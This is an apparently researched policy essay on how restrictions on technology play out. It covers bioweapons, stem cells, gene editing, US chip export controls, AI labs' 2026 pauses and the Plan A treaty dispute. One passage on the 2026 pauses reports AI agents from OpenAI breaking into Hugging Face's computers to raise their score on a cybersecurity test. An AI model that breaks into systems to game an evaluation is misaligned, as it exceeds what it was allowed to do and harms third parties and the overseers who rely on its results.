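Governments and scientists have restricted several kinds of work that people already knew how to do, whereas nobody knows how to build a nanofactory. These cases show who stopped, who continued, and whether those who continued were the careless ones, as Yudkowsky assumed in 2001.

### Five effects

Besides the selection effect that worried Yudkowsky, a restriction can move work abroad, drive it into secrecy, concentrate it in firms that can afford to comply, or lead people to build their own substitutes for what they can no longer buy. Several of these often occur together, and each can raise or lower the danger.

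| Effect | Why the danger might rise | Why it might fall |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | The remaining developers are less careful on average | There are fewer developers |
| Relocation | The new country may have weaker rules | The new country may have stronger rules |
| Secrecy | Outsiders can't catch mistakes | Hiding slows the work down |
| Concentration | One firm's mistake or ambition matters more | Officials have fewer firms to watch |
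| Substitution | The restricted party no longer depends on anyone who could restrain it | It works more slowly until the substitute is good enough |

### When a larger careless share means more danger

A ban that only careful developers obey always increases the share of careless developers among those still working. It may also increase the danger, depending on how the danger arises, as two simple models with invented figures show.

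In the first model, any project can cause a catastrophe on its own, so the risks add up. Suppose eight careful projects each have a 0.5 per cent chance of doing so in a given year, and two careless projects each have a 3 per cent chance. The careful projects contribute 4 per cent and the careless ones 6 per cent, for a total of about 10 per cent a year (addition slightly overstates the risk, which is closer to 9.6 per cent). If a ban stops only the careful projects, the careless share of projects rises from 20 to 100 per cent, but the yearly risk falls to about 6 per cent. It falls further if the ban also stops one of the careless projects.

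The ban would make things worse if each remaining project became more than 1.67 times as dangerous, going from 3 per cent to over 5. Secrecy might make them that dangerous, and so might the loss of careful projects whose published safety methods they relied on. The ban would also backfire if it attracted two new careless projects, for example by leaving customers with no lawful supplier, because the total would then be 12 per cent.

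In general, if the obedient projects contribute a risk *C* and the others a risk *D*, the ban raises the total only if it makes the others more dangerous by a factor greater than

1 + *C* / *D*.

If the careful projects were ten times safer than in the example, this factor would be only 1.07, and the benefit would disappear if the outlaws became even slightly less safe. So the case against a ban is strongest when the careful developers are very safe.

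A ban might even make the remaining projects safer by leaving them fewer rivals. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, warn that developers racing to be first may invest less in safety research, accept fewer delays for testing, and avoid control methods that make their systems slower or less capable. If the loss of eight competitors let the two careless projects take more time, and their risks fell to 2 per cent each, the total risk would be 4 per cent.

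In the second model, only the first project to succeed matters, as with a catalytic technology. Suppose a careful project has an 80 per cent chance of finishing first, and the risk of catastrophe is 5 per cent if a careful project wins and 30 per cent if a careless one does. The overall risk is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 30, which is again 10 per cent. If a ban stops all the careful projects, the risk becomes 30 per cent multiplied by the chance that an evader succeeds. The ban therefore helps only if that chance is below one third. Careful developers reduce the risk in this model because they may finish before a careless one does.

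The chance that an evader has succeeded grows with time. If it were 5 per cent a year, the cumulative chance would pass one third in the eighth year of the ban. Lifting the ban earlier wouldn't necessarily help. After five years, there would be about a 23 per cent chance that an evader had already succeeded, and if none had, lifting the ban would restart the original race. If that race were as risky as before, the overall risk would be about 14.5 per cent, which is worse than having no ban. The five years would be worthwhile only if people used them to cut the risk of the later race from 10 per cent to about 4 per cent.

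The first model fits accidents and attacks that could come from any developer in any year. The second fits an AI that improves itself so quickly that no rival can catch up. People who agree about how careful outlaws are may therefore still disagree about bans on AI, because they disagree about which of these dangers is the main one.

### Soviet biological weapons

The United States renounced biological weapons, while the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme after the 1972 convention. This combined a selection effect with a secrecy effect. Part of the Soviet work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. By the 1980s the programme employed tens of thousands of people. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who emigrated in 1992, later wrote that he and his colleagues had believed the Americans were cheating too.

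The people who carried on were certainly careless. In April 1979 a military plant in Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores that killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the Russian government did not admit the military was responsible until 1992. Because of the secrecy, doctors treated patients without knowing what had happened, and foreign experts spent years arguing about the cause.

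But the Soviet programme was already secret and dangerous before the convention. In 1971 a smallpox outbreak in Aralsk, a port on the Aral Sea, killed three people after what was probably an open-air weapons test. The American programme had accidents too, and three of its workers died of infections they caught on the job. The convention confirmed the end of one dangerous programme and failed to stop another, so it didn't replace careful developers with careless ones. If the total risk is the sum of the risks from each programme, ending the American one still reduced it.

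The case is more worrying under the second model. If biological weapons had given their first successful developer lasting control over everyone else, the renunciation would have left the Soviet Union nearly alone in the race for about two decades.

### Stem cells

In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells to cell lines that already existed. He did not ban the research, so anyone with private money could lawfully derive new lines.

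American output dropped at first. In *Growing Stem Cells* (2012), the economists Jeffrey Furman, Fiona Murray and Scott Stern estimated that in the first few years it was 35 to 40 per cent below what they would have expected without the restriction. It then recovered between 2004 and 2007, mainly because of scientists who were at leading universities or worked with foreign colleagues. So the work became concentrated among people with access to other funding. California's voters added to this in 2004 by approving $3 billion for stem-cell research.

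Some work also moved abroad. Roger Pedersen, a prominent researcher in San Francisco, left for Cambridge in 2001. Britain allowed scientists to derive new stem cell lines but required a licence for every project that used human embryos, whereas privately funded American laboratories had no comparable national regulator. Scientists who moved to Britain therefore came under stricter oversight, which probably made their work more careful.

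In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka's group in Kyoto developed a substitute for embryonic stem cells by turning ordinary mouse cells into cells that behaved much like them. In 2007 his group and an American one did the same with human cells. Objections to using embryos helped motivate this research, but the American funding limit can't be given much credit for a discovery made in Japan.

### He Jiankui's gene-edited babies

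In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, to try to make them resistant to HIV. Chinese guidelines from 2003 prohibited this use of embryos but carried no criminal penalties. He had worked largely in secret, and a court later found that he and his colleagues had forged ethical review documents.

This case supports Yudkowsky's assumption better than the others. Many laboratories could have edited an embryo and started a pregnancy, but most scientists in the field thought it was too early to try, and the man who went ahead did it badly. His edits did not reproduce the natural mutation that protects people from HIV, and in one twin they altered only one of the two copies of the gene. Several American scientists knew about his plans, and some advised him against them, but none stopped him or made the plans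 public. The informal pressure among colleagues that Yudkowsky relied on failed even though no ban had driven He into hiding.

In December 2019 the court sentenced He to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan for practising medicine illegally. China then made implanting a gene-edited embryo a separate crime, from March 2021. The Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov announced in 2019 that he wanted to edit embryos too, but did not go ahead after Russian health officials called it premature. A third child was born from He's experiment, but by the end of 2025 nobody else was known to have produced a gene-edited baby. By then American start-ups were raising money for research on embryo editing, and one was reportedly considering countries where the procedure might be legal.

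If the restriction on creating gene-edited children had to prevent every case, it had failed by 2018. But three children with edited genes do not change the world as the first superintelligent AI might. The restriction was meant to keep the practice rare until scientists understood it, and it has mostly done so.

### Where restraint held

Human cloning was one of Yudkowsky's examples of a technology that a ban might keep rare, and so far it has been rarer than he expected. A company linked to a religious sect claimed in December 2002 to have produced a cloned baby but never supplied evidence, and no birth has been confirmed since. The law is only part of the reason, because cloning primates is difficult and very few people want a cloned child. Scientists in Shanghai implanted dozens of embryos to get the two cloned monkeys they announced in 2018.

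Countries agreed in 1995 to ban laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, before any army depended on them. Armies gave up little because they could still use lasers for aiming, measuring distance and temporarily dazzling people.

Scientists have also stopped without any law. In January 2012, researchers who had made bird flu spread between ferrets joined others in the field in a halt to such work, which was planned for 60 days but lasted about a year. The group was small, its members knew one another, and most depended on the same few funders. The 1974 halt on recombinant DNA experiments had similar advantages.

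In these cases the forbidden work offered little reward, or the people who gave it up expected to resume it soon. Developers of advanced AI, by contrast, are competing for very large profits, and a permanent ban would never let them resume their work.

### Chinese developers under export controls

American chip controls select developers by nationality, regardless of how careful or reckless they are. The controls are therefore poor evidence of whether people who develop illegally are careless, but they are the best current evidence on relocation and substitution.

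The remote-access rule of November 2026 is partly a response to Chinese companies renting American chips in Southeast Asia. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule also requires licences for shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Tang and Tran had warned in February that closing one channel could push demand into another. Companies that can't rent chips may try harder to buy or smuggle them, and they have less need to rent if they can buy. It is too early to tell how much demand will shift under the rule.

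Chinese AI labs are now replacing restricted US chips with domestic ones. DeepSeek is reportedly training its next flagship models on Huawei chips, and Alibaba's chief executive has confirmed that his company is training its next models on its own chips, according to Head Topics' *US Chip Curbs Push Chinese AI Labs Toward Huawei Ascend Processors*. In early 2025, CNAS could find only two notable Chinese models trained on domestic chips.

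People disagree about whether the controls slowed China or spurred it on. Lupa.cz's *Opačný efekt sankcí, Čína vytvořila vlastní AI čipy a podíl Nvidie klesá* argues that they backfired, citing estimates from the research firm IDC that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market has fallen to 34 per cent while Huawei's has grown to 28 per cent. According to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei*, Huawei's Eric Xu says his company already outsells Nvidia in China, though he admits that figures on Nvidia's share are hard to collect. Xataka's *Huawei acelera su plan para diseñar chips sin depender de Occidente* quotes Nvidia's Jensen Huang as saying that its share fell from 95 per cent to 50 per cent. Both men's claims conflict with IDC's estimates if they refer to the same market and time.

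All of them agree that Nvidia's share has fallen, but market share doesn't measure how much computing China has. Suppose, again with invented figures, that without the controls China would have acquired 100 units of computing, 95 from Nvidia and 5 from Chinese makers, and that with them it gets 20 from each. The domestic share has risen from 5 per cent to 50 and domestic output has quadrupled, but China has less than half the computing it would have had. In that case the controls would have slowed Chinese AI even though they spurred Chinese chipmakers.

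The evidence on chip supply suggests that something like this has happened. Tang and Tran cite an estimate that the American licensing policy of January 2026 would let China buy almost a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips Chinese factories were expected to make that year. Xu concedes that Huawei can't meet demand even within China. Huawei and its manufacturing partner SMIC make their chips on older equipment, and Chinese high-bandwidth memory is one or two generations behind. Huawei tries to compensate by linking thousands of weaker chips. Its next AI chip, the Ascend 960, will not be on sale until 2027 and will still trail Nvidia's best, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). The smuggling, which may have supplied a third of the country's computing capacity, also points to a shortage.

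The shortage mostly affects developers who train large models. An analyst quoted by Head Topics said the effect on training was acute, while the founder of an education company said firms building applications had barely noticed the shortage.

China wanted its own chips before the main controls existed. Beijing announced a plan for greater self-sufficiency in 2015, seven years earlier. It has also discouraged imports that Washington allowed, and reportedly approved some purchases of foreign chips only if the buyer took domestic ones as well. Tang and Tran conclude that offering the H200 does not appear to have changed China's course, and they expect China to rely on imported chips only until domestic production grows. If they are right, the controls have contributed less to the development of Chinese substitutes than critics say, and lifting the controls would do less to keep China dependent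 on American chips than Nvidia's supporters hope.

Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* reports analysts' forecast of a market share that would leave American suppliers with very little influence. The United States could then no longer slow Chinese developers by refusing to sell them chips, and location checks on American chips would miss most of China's computing. A worldwide limit on AI would need Chinese inspectors and Chinese consent. Export controls therefore give governments more time now but take away some of their control later, which is worthwhile only if governments use the time or if the most dangerous systems arrive before Chinese factories catch up.

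### Anthropic's pause pledge

Voluntary restraint carries no penalties, so the developers who stop are even more likely to be the cautious ones than under a ban. In 2023, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, promised to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. It weakened that promise in February 2026 and, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

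This condition makes sense if only the first developer to succeed matters. A company with a large lead can pause and still finish first, but one without a lead would let a rival it may consider less careful finish first. If each unsafe project adds to the total risk instead, a company reduces the danger by stopping its own, whatever its rivals do.

The condition also means that the promise to pause doesn't apply in a close race, when the pressure to skip safety work is likely to be greatest. If three companies are close together and all follow this policy, none has a significant lead, so none pauses. And each company judges for itself how far ahead it is.

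Supporters of Anthropic's approach could reply that a careful company influences the others by staying in the race, which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls the "Race to the Top". In a passage quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he says that other companies often copied Anthropic's safety practices after losing recruits to it. Mowshowitz, who writes about the industry, objects that Anthropic's progress also encourages rivals to build superintelligence sooner. If he is right, a careful developer that stops would slow the careless ones as well, contrary to the usual argument about selection. Amodei's evidence is an insider's account of recruitment, and it doesn't show which influence is stronger.

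### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to improve their score on a cybersecurity test. That month, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the American government to help develop ways to slow the whole industry. They wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a prisoner's dilemma in which each laboratory might prefer that everyone slow down but gains by continuing whether or not the others slow down.

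Two of the companies did slow some of their work over the following months, without any law requiring it:

| Period | What stopped | What continued |
|---|---|---|
| July and August | OpenAI paused one stage of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and postponed its largest planned run of that kind | Smaller training runs and tests |
| Summer | Anthropic temporarily slowed some of its work | Its other development |
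| September | OpenAI stopped training its most capable models until 1 October | Work on less capable models |
| November to January | Anthropic postponed the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks | Smaller-scale research |

These pauses disrupted the companies' work. OpenAI reported great expense and research delays while it rebuilt its security, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' abilities to safety and security work, and was transferring more than 100 others, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

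But the companies were mostly responding to their own problems. OpenAI stopped because its agents had attacked another company and, in September, because a configuration error had given a research model limited internet access. It had good reasons to fix these problems even if it cared nothing about the wider race. Anthropic's last delay is better evidence of restraint, since Amodei said no incident had caused it.

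Mowshowitz noted in *AI #196* that in November, while Anthropic's training was on hold, OpenAI released new versions of its Astra and Sol models, and Google's Gemini Neon was also available. OpenAI's releases show that the pauses did little to change what customers could buy, but they don't show that OpenAI broke any promise, because a company can pause training and still sell models it has already trained.

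The pauses were also short compared with the speed of progress. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's internal data and found that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). If Anthropic stopped for six weeks and worked at that pace for the other 46, it would still make about 1.8 times as much progress in a year as before.

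Outsiders had few ways to check what had stopped. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but did not say so until 23 October. The evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. The company told them it had repaired all the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of case-by-case decisions.

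The leading AI projects already keep much of their work out of public view without a ban. Anthropic, for example, removed much of METR's report before publication, partly for commercial reasons and partly because the details might help others go faster. Yudkowsky feared that a ban would take AI projects out of public view, but a ban would reduce openness less today than it would have in 2001.

Anthropic had said that a pause would hold only if the leading laboratories joined and could credibly show that they had slowed, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. In the same article, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubted that the company really wanted to slow down. The events of the autumn fit both views, since a company might pause for six weeks and then carry on whether it sincerely wanted a joint slowdown or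 only wanted to appear responsible.

### Who can afford to comply

By 30 November, Amodei was asking for legislation. He wrote that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law", according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article. His proposals include compulsory risk assessments, independent audits, outside evaluators working inside the companies, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to develop the next one. Such a law would remove the disadvantage of being the only American company to slow down, though it would not bind developers in China. Amodei answers that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions.

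David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls the plan regulatory capture, meaning that large companies would shape the rules to their own advantage. He argues that its demands are fixed costs, which large laboratories can absorb but small firms can't. His argument holds where a cost really is fixed. If audits and evaluators cost $20 million a year (an invented figure), a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1 per cent of it on them, while a start-up with $10 million in revenue would have to spend twice that revenue.

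Some safety costs, however, are lower for smaller companies. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing as the work it monitors. A smaller company using the same methods would need less monitoring and pay less for it, although it would still have to build or buy the system.

Lawmakers can also exempt small developers. A compute threshold like the European Union's would spare most of the small custom models that Sacks wants to protect. But some safety advocates worry about small models that people can download and modify, and a threshold high enough to spare start-ups would also exempt many of those.

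Existing law favours some large companies over others. According to Morrison Foerster, the new licence requirement for chips going to Malaysia and the other four countries generally exempts buyers with American headquarters, as long as the seller reports the shipment. An American cloud company can therefore keep expanding there while a local competitor has to apply for a licence. BIS has a sensible reason for the exemption, since it can punish an American company more easily if the chips disappear. But the exemption also leaves a few American firms in control of more of the region's computing.

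## How a narrow rule becomes a broad one

In 2019, American controls aimed at Chinese AI applied to a list of named companies. By the end of 2026, they covered whole classes of chips, buyers in Malaysia and Brazil, and customers who only rent computing over the internet. Opponents of restrictions often predict this kind of growth and use it to argue against even a modest first rule.

### What counts as scope expansion

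A rule's scope expands when it comes to cover things it did not cover when lawmakers adopted it. A planned review is different, because those who vote for the rule know the review is coming. The House version of the Sanders–Casar bill, for example, would let an official adjust its compute threshold every year. Lowering the threshold in 2028 would carry out that bill, though its supporters can't know today how low the official will set it.

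Closing a loophole changes a rule's text to preserve its original effect. Nvidia designed the A800 chip to fall just under the 2022 limits, so a new limit that caught it covered more products but served the same aim. Whether a change closes a loophole or expands the rule depends on how officials describe their aim, and if they describe it broadly enough, they can present almost any expansion as closing a loophole. For example, a rule on renting chips in Malaysia is an expansion if officials only wanted to keep certain chips out of China, but it closes a loophole if they wanted to limit Chinese companies' computing.

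Some rules are broad from the start. The MIRI draft treaty would restrict AI research from its first day, so objections to that restriction apply to the draft itself, not to a possible later expansion.

When a broad rule follows a narrow one, the narrow rule didn't necessarily cause it. *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (Volokh, 2003) defines a slippery slope as any case where a decision you might like materially raises the chance that others will make a decision you oppose. Volokh, a law professor, thought the important question was whether other voters, judges and legislators were likely to draw a line between the two decisions, not whether somebody could draw a clear one.

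### Why rules grow

Evasion is the most direct cause. When buyers switch to a substitute, officials have to cover the substitute or accept that the rule achieves less. Volokh called one version of this an "enforcement need" slippery slope, and he showed that it can happen even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose that marijuana is legal, that any change in the law needs 55 per cent of the vote, and that voters rank three policies as follows:

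| Share of voters | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Legal | Mild ban | Harsh ban |
| 20% | Legal | Harsh ban | Mild ban |
| 20% | Mild ban | Legal | Harsh ban |
| 10% | Mild ban | Harsh ban | Legal |
| 10% | Harsh ban | Legal | Mild ban |
| 30% | Harsh ban | Mild ban | Legal |

A direct proposal for a harsh ban gets 50 per cent of the vote and fails, but a mild ban gets 60 per cent and passes. After the mild ban takes effect, a proposal to enforce it harshly also gets 60 per cent, because one group of voters dislikes the ban but dislikes lawbreaking even more. A proposal to repeal the ban would then get only 50 per cent and fail. The voters who wanted only a mild ban have therefore helped bring about the result they like least.

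The numbers are invented, but people do hold such views about chips. A member of Congress can doubt that export controls are wise and still think smugglers shouldn't get away with breaking them.

The compute needed for a given ability keeps falling, so a rule based on a compute threshold has to cover smaller and smaller clusters to keep stopping the same thing. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that enforcement becomes more expensive as the threshold falls, because more people are able to break the rule. That expense might persuade a government to stop lowering the threshold. But even an unchanged threshold can cover more ordinary activity as chips improve. The one that Hibbard proposed in 2003 for powerful learning machines would now cover a single chip.

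Vague wording lets an agency broaden a rule through interpretation. BIS's 2023 rule restricted chips "for an entity" with its headquarters in China, and three years later the agency said those words had always covered remote computing.

A first rule can also make the next one cheaper. In another of Volokh's examples, a city considers putting cameras on street lamps. A fifth of voters want no cameras, a fifth want cameras without face recognition or permanent recordings, and three-fifths want cameras with both. But 30 per cent of the voters in each group that wants cameras object to the cost. Full surveillance would get 42 per cent and fail, while simple cameras would get 56 per cent and pass. A few years later the city has already paid for the cameras, so no one objects to the cost and full surveillance gets 60 per cent.

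Information, like equipment, can make it easier to broaden a rule. Volokh thought a register of guns would make a later ban easier to enforce, because the police would know which homes to search. He noted that confiscation had followed registration in England, New York City and Australia, though he conceded that nobody can be sure registration helped cause it. A register of chip locations would similarly help a government that later wanted to seize chips or restrict smaller clusters. Seven of the eight treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include such a register.

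BIS's enforcement budget rose by $44 million for the 2026 fiscal year, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). The agency has asked for another $215 million for 2027, which would more than double its enforcement team and add specialised engineers. Those engineers could check compliance with existing rules, but they would also make more complicated rules practical.

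Volokh's voting examples don't fully apply to BIS, because the agency can change its rules without a vote in Congress. He also said he had not focused on administrative decisions. An agency can both expand and withdraw rules more easily than a legislature can.

Finally, a rule can change what people think is reasonable. In *Attitude-Altering Slippery Slopes*, Volokh argued that people tend to infer from a law's existence that the reasons for it are sound, and may then accept other laws that rest on the same reasons. In 2001, Yudkowsky expected public disapproval of AI to slow AI research, and possibly other technologies too if the disapproval was part of a general movement against technology. He thought the most likely cause was panic, which would also make unworkable policies more likely to pass.

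There is limited evidence that restrictions spread between technologies in this way. In January 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security imposed export controls on two kinds of biotechnology equipment, partly because the data they produce could help train AI models for biology. But the decision was based on a specific argument about what the equipment could do, and doesn't show a general turn against technology.

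### American chip controls since 2019

The main steps in the chip controls went in both directions:

| Date | Change | What drove it | Effect on scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Licences required for exports to Huawei, SenseTime and other named companies | Alleged sanctions violations and surveillance of Uyghurs | Wider |
| October 2022 | Licences required for advanced chips going to anyone in China | Military uses of AI and supercomputers | Wider |
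| October 2023 | New technical limits, and licences for more countries | Chips designed to fit the old limits, and sales through third countries | Wider |
| January 2025 | Licences required for most of the world, and for some model weights | Smuggling and offshore data centres | Wider |
| April 2025 | Licence required for Nvidia's H20 | Fear that the H20 would end up in Chinese supercomputers | Wider |
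| May 2025 | BIS stops enforcing the worldwide rule | A new administration, and objections from industry | Narrower |
| September 2025 | Controls extended to companies that listed firms mostly own | Diversion through subsidiaries | Wider |
| November 2025 | BIS suspends that extension for a year | Trade talks with China | Narrower |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for the H200 and similar chips | A wish to sell American chips in China | Narrower |
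| November 2026 | Licences required for large-scale remote access | Chinese companies renting chips abroad | Wider |

The 2019 controls applied to particular companies. Huawei could still buy chips made in Taiwan, so in 2020 the Commerce Department extended its authority to certain goods that foreign factories make with American technology. The extension affected much more than chips for Huawei's phones. In June 2026, according to Miller & Chevalier, BIS fined the German company Bosch about $36 million because two of its German subsidiaries had supplied sensors and car software to Huawei or its affiliates. The plants that made the goods were in Germany, but they relied on equipment that counted as a product of American technology.

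In October 2022 the controls began to restrict what a whole country could buy, regardless of what the individual buyer had done. To cover chips made abroad, BIS reused the legal tool it had developed against Huawei. This is good evidence for Volokh's point about cost, since officials already had a tested way to control foreign factories. It doesn't show that the 2019 listings caused the later rules, because American worries about Chinese military AI would probably have produced some restriction anyway.

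The 2023 rule mostly closed a loophole. The 2022 limits had applied only to chips that combined fast processing with fast links to other chips, so Nvidia slowed the links. BIS dropped the test for links and added a measure of processing power relative to a chip's size. After only a year, a rule about military supercomputers had come to cover the RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers that sold for about $1,600. BIS had provided a lighter procedure for powerful chips not designed or marketed for data centres, but within about two months Nvidia released a slightly slower version of the card for China. Ordinary buyers in the United States could still get the original.

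The worldwide rule of January 2025 was a larger step, because it would have given American officials a say over data centres in friendly countries. It sorted countries into three tiers. The closest allies were exempt, most other countries could expect approval for ordinary purchases, and China and similar countries could expect refusal. BIS announced in May that it would withdraw the rule, and formally withdrew it 18 months later. But a second rule, which the agency had published the day after the first, stayed in force. It added reporting duties for chip factories and a form for vetting customers.

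A government can expand a rule with little procedure. In the H20 decision, it only had to tell Nvidia that it needed a licence for the H20 and for any other chip with similar memory or link speeds. Until then, the main limits had concerned processing power. Officials began granting H20 licences again that summer.

The extension to subsidiaries would have covered any company at least 50 per cent owned by firms on BIS's lists. BIS suspended it in less than two months, but under the terms of the suspension the broader rule would take effect on 10 November 2026 unless BIS acted again.

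The January 2026 change narrowed a prohibition by letting sellers get licences for chips that officials had routinely refused, but it also widened supervision by attaching conditions. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026), says the conditions include identity checks on customers and their customers' customers, certificates of physical security, and tests by an outside laboratory. Buyers who had no lawful access before are better off under these terms, but collecting this information also gives the government some of what it would need for a stricter rule.

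The controls are much broader than they were in 2019, even after the reversals. The list of restricted organisations has also tended to grow, though not automatically. BIS added 143 organisations and removed one in 2025, then added and removed none in the first half of 2026. Most expansions of the controls responded to a particular way of getting chips, which supports the claim that evasion leads to broader controls. Most of the reversals resulted from trade talks, commercial interests and a change of president.

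### Treaty proposals that reach beyond AI chips

A treaty on AI could grow in the same way, but most of the published proposals stay close to specialised hardware. Koopmanschap and Barten list the measures in eight of them:

| Measure | Proposals that include it |
|---|---|
| Register of chip locations | 7 |
| Official approval before training | 4 |
| Licences for developers or users | 2 |
| Monitoring where AI researchers work | 2 |
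| Export controls on chips not made for AI | 1 |

Both documents that include monitoring of researchers come from MIRI, and one of them is a catalogue of about a hundred possible methods. MIRI's draft treaty is the only proposal to restrict exports of other chips. Critics are therefore wrong to describe these measures as typical of AI treaties, though the measures might become typical if a narrower treaty began to fail.

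MIRI included restrictions on research because it expected a limit on AI chips to become less effective. Scher and colleagues would prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence and research that endangers the treaty's verification. The second category would presumably include ways to train a powerful model on ordinary chips or on scattered machines. Its boundary depends on what inspectors can detect. If they could detect only large data centres, many improvements in efficiency would count as dangerous. Better inspection would let researchers do more.

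A government could monitor where researchers work without reading their messages. It might notice only that twenty specialists in AI training had left their jobs and moved to the same town. That could help expose a secret project, because skilled staff are among the scarcer things such a project needs. But the list of people to watch would grow as more people learned the necessary skills, and some would fall under suspicion for changing careers.

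### The dispute over Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040: Plan A*. It recommends a deal between the United States and China to delay superintelligence until 2040, instead of 2030 as the group would otherwise expect. Each country would move its AI chips into licensed data centres that the other could inspect. The aim, according to *Introducing Plan A*, is to be confident that at least 98.5 per cent of China's chips are under control.

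The plan's formal scope is fairly narrow. According to Rodriguez and Cox, about 99 per cent of the computing relevant to AI is in large data centres that countries could declare, and each country would regulate its own companies. They estimate that the plan would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre. Chip factories, their customers and data centres would have to register and accept inspections, and buyers would need permission to resell chips.

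Several critics nevertheless called the plan Orwellian or a "global panopticon". Alexander, who worked on the plan, replied that it resembles American rules on addictive medicines. Factories and pharmacies that handle Xanax have to register, keep it secure and accept inspections. These rules annoy doctors and sometimes cause shortages, but they don't intrude on most people. He roughly guessed that the plan would make chips more heavily regulated than about 95% of American industries, but he didn't expect it to create a surveillance state. A chip expert he consulted also put the industry at the 95th percentile under the plan, up from the 20th.

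He also argued that the rule could leave home computers alone. An H100 costs about $40,000, so he thought people could be fairly sure that a cheaper device didn't contain such a chip. Linking many small chips is inefficient, and the largest successful training run across scattered sites has reached only about 0.1 per cent of the scale of a leading model. By the plan's estimate, training one leading model on consumer devices would take 5 to 10 per cent of all the phones and computers in the world, which nobody could assemble in secret.

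This is a good answer for 2026 but a weaker one for the 2030s. Alexander says the price of a given amount of computing power falls by about 30 per cent a year. At that rate, computing power that costs $40,000 now would cost $2,000 in about eight and a half years, well before the plan ends. To keep the rule from covering home computers, officials would have to raise the limit for each chip as technology improved, even as better training methods gave them a reason to lower it. If the compute needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, a task that now takes 5 per cent of the world's consumer devices would take less than 0.2 per cent after three years.

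Plan A might make this problem worse. It would require companies to publish the research behind their models, to stop any one company or country from gaining too much power, but publication would also spread efficient methods to people with ordinary computers. MIRI would restrict the research instead. A treaty that leaves both research and home computers unrestricted depends on the most dangerous abilities always needing specialised hardware.

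The plan does cover consumer chips. If production were on course to reach about twice today's level, the plan proposes considering tradable permits to limit it, a redesign that would prevent the chips from training AI, or both. At current growth rates this would happen in the mid-2030s. Alexander says nobody would need a licence for a laptop, though buyers might pay a tax for a while. Because the plan states the trigger in advance, this is closer to a planned review than to a hidden expansion. It still contradicts any promise that the rule will apply only to specialised chips.

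Redesigning consumer chips may also be harder than the plan suggests, since graphics and AI both depend on multiplying large grids of numbers. In 2021 Nvidia limited how well some of its gaming cards could mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum, and by mid-2022 users could bypass the limit completely. A chip that blocked every attempt to train AI might also have to restrict other uses.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* raises an objection that Alexander's points about laptops don't answer. The essay predicts that nearly everyone will use AI for business, engineering and politics, and Plan A would put nearly all of that AI in data centres where governments could physically read the traffic. People's own computers could remain unregulated while most of what they cared about happened in those data centres. Surveillance would then expand without any change to the rule, because daily life would move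 into places the rule already covers.

Plan A would protect privacy by forbidding AI companies to keep some users' data. The essay's author objects that full protection would cover at most 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide, while up to 100 billion, a million times as many, could run without it. The author also calls the privacy rule "completely detachable", because either government could drop it and keep the monitoring equipment. Volokh's example of street cameras raises the same problem, because expanding surveillance costs little once the equipment is installed.

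Plan A's defenders conceded in a reply that the two countries might adopt a more authoritarian version, but argued that every other likely course had the same defect and gave the public less information. They added that the plan would still work acceptably with much more private computing and without its ban on new open-weight models. If so, the authors could remove some of the most disputed parts with little loss of safety.

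Alexander similarly conceded that a less idealistic government might pass the parts of the plan that concentrate power and omit the parts that spread it. His main defence was that much of the feared surveillance already exists. Before a ChatGPT user killed eight people in Canada in February 2026, OpenAI staff had discussed reporting that person to the police, and the company had decided against it. The example shows that companies can monitor conversations without any law on chips, but giving governments access as well could still make a difference.

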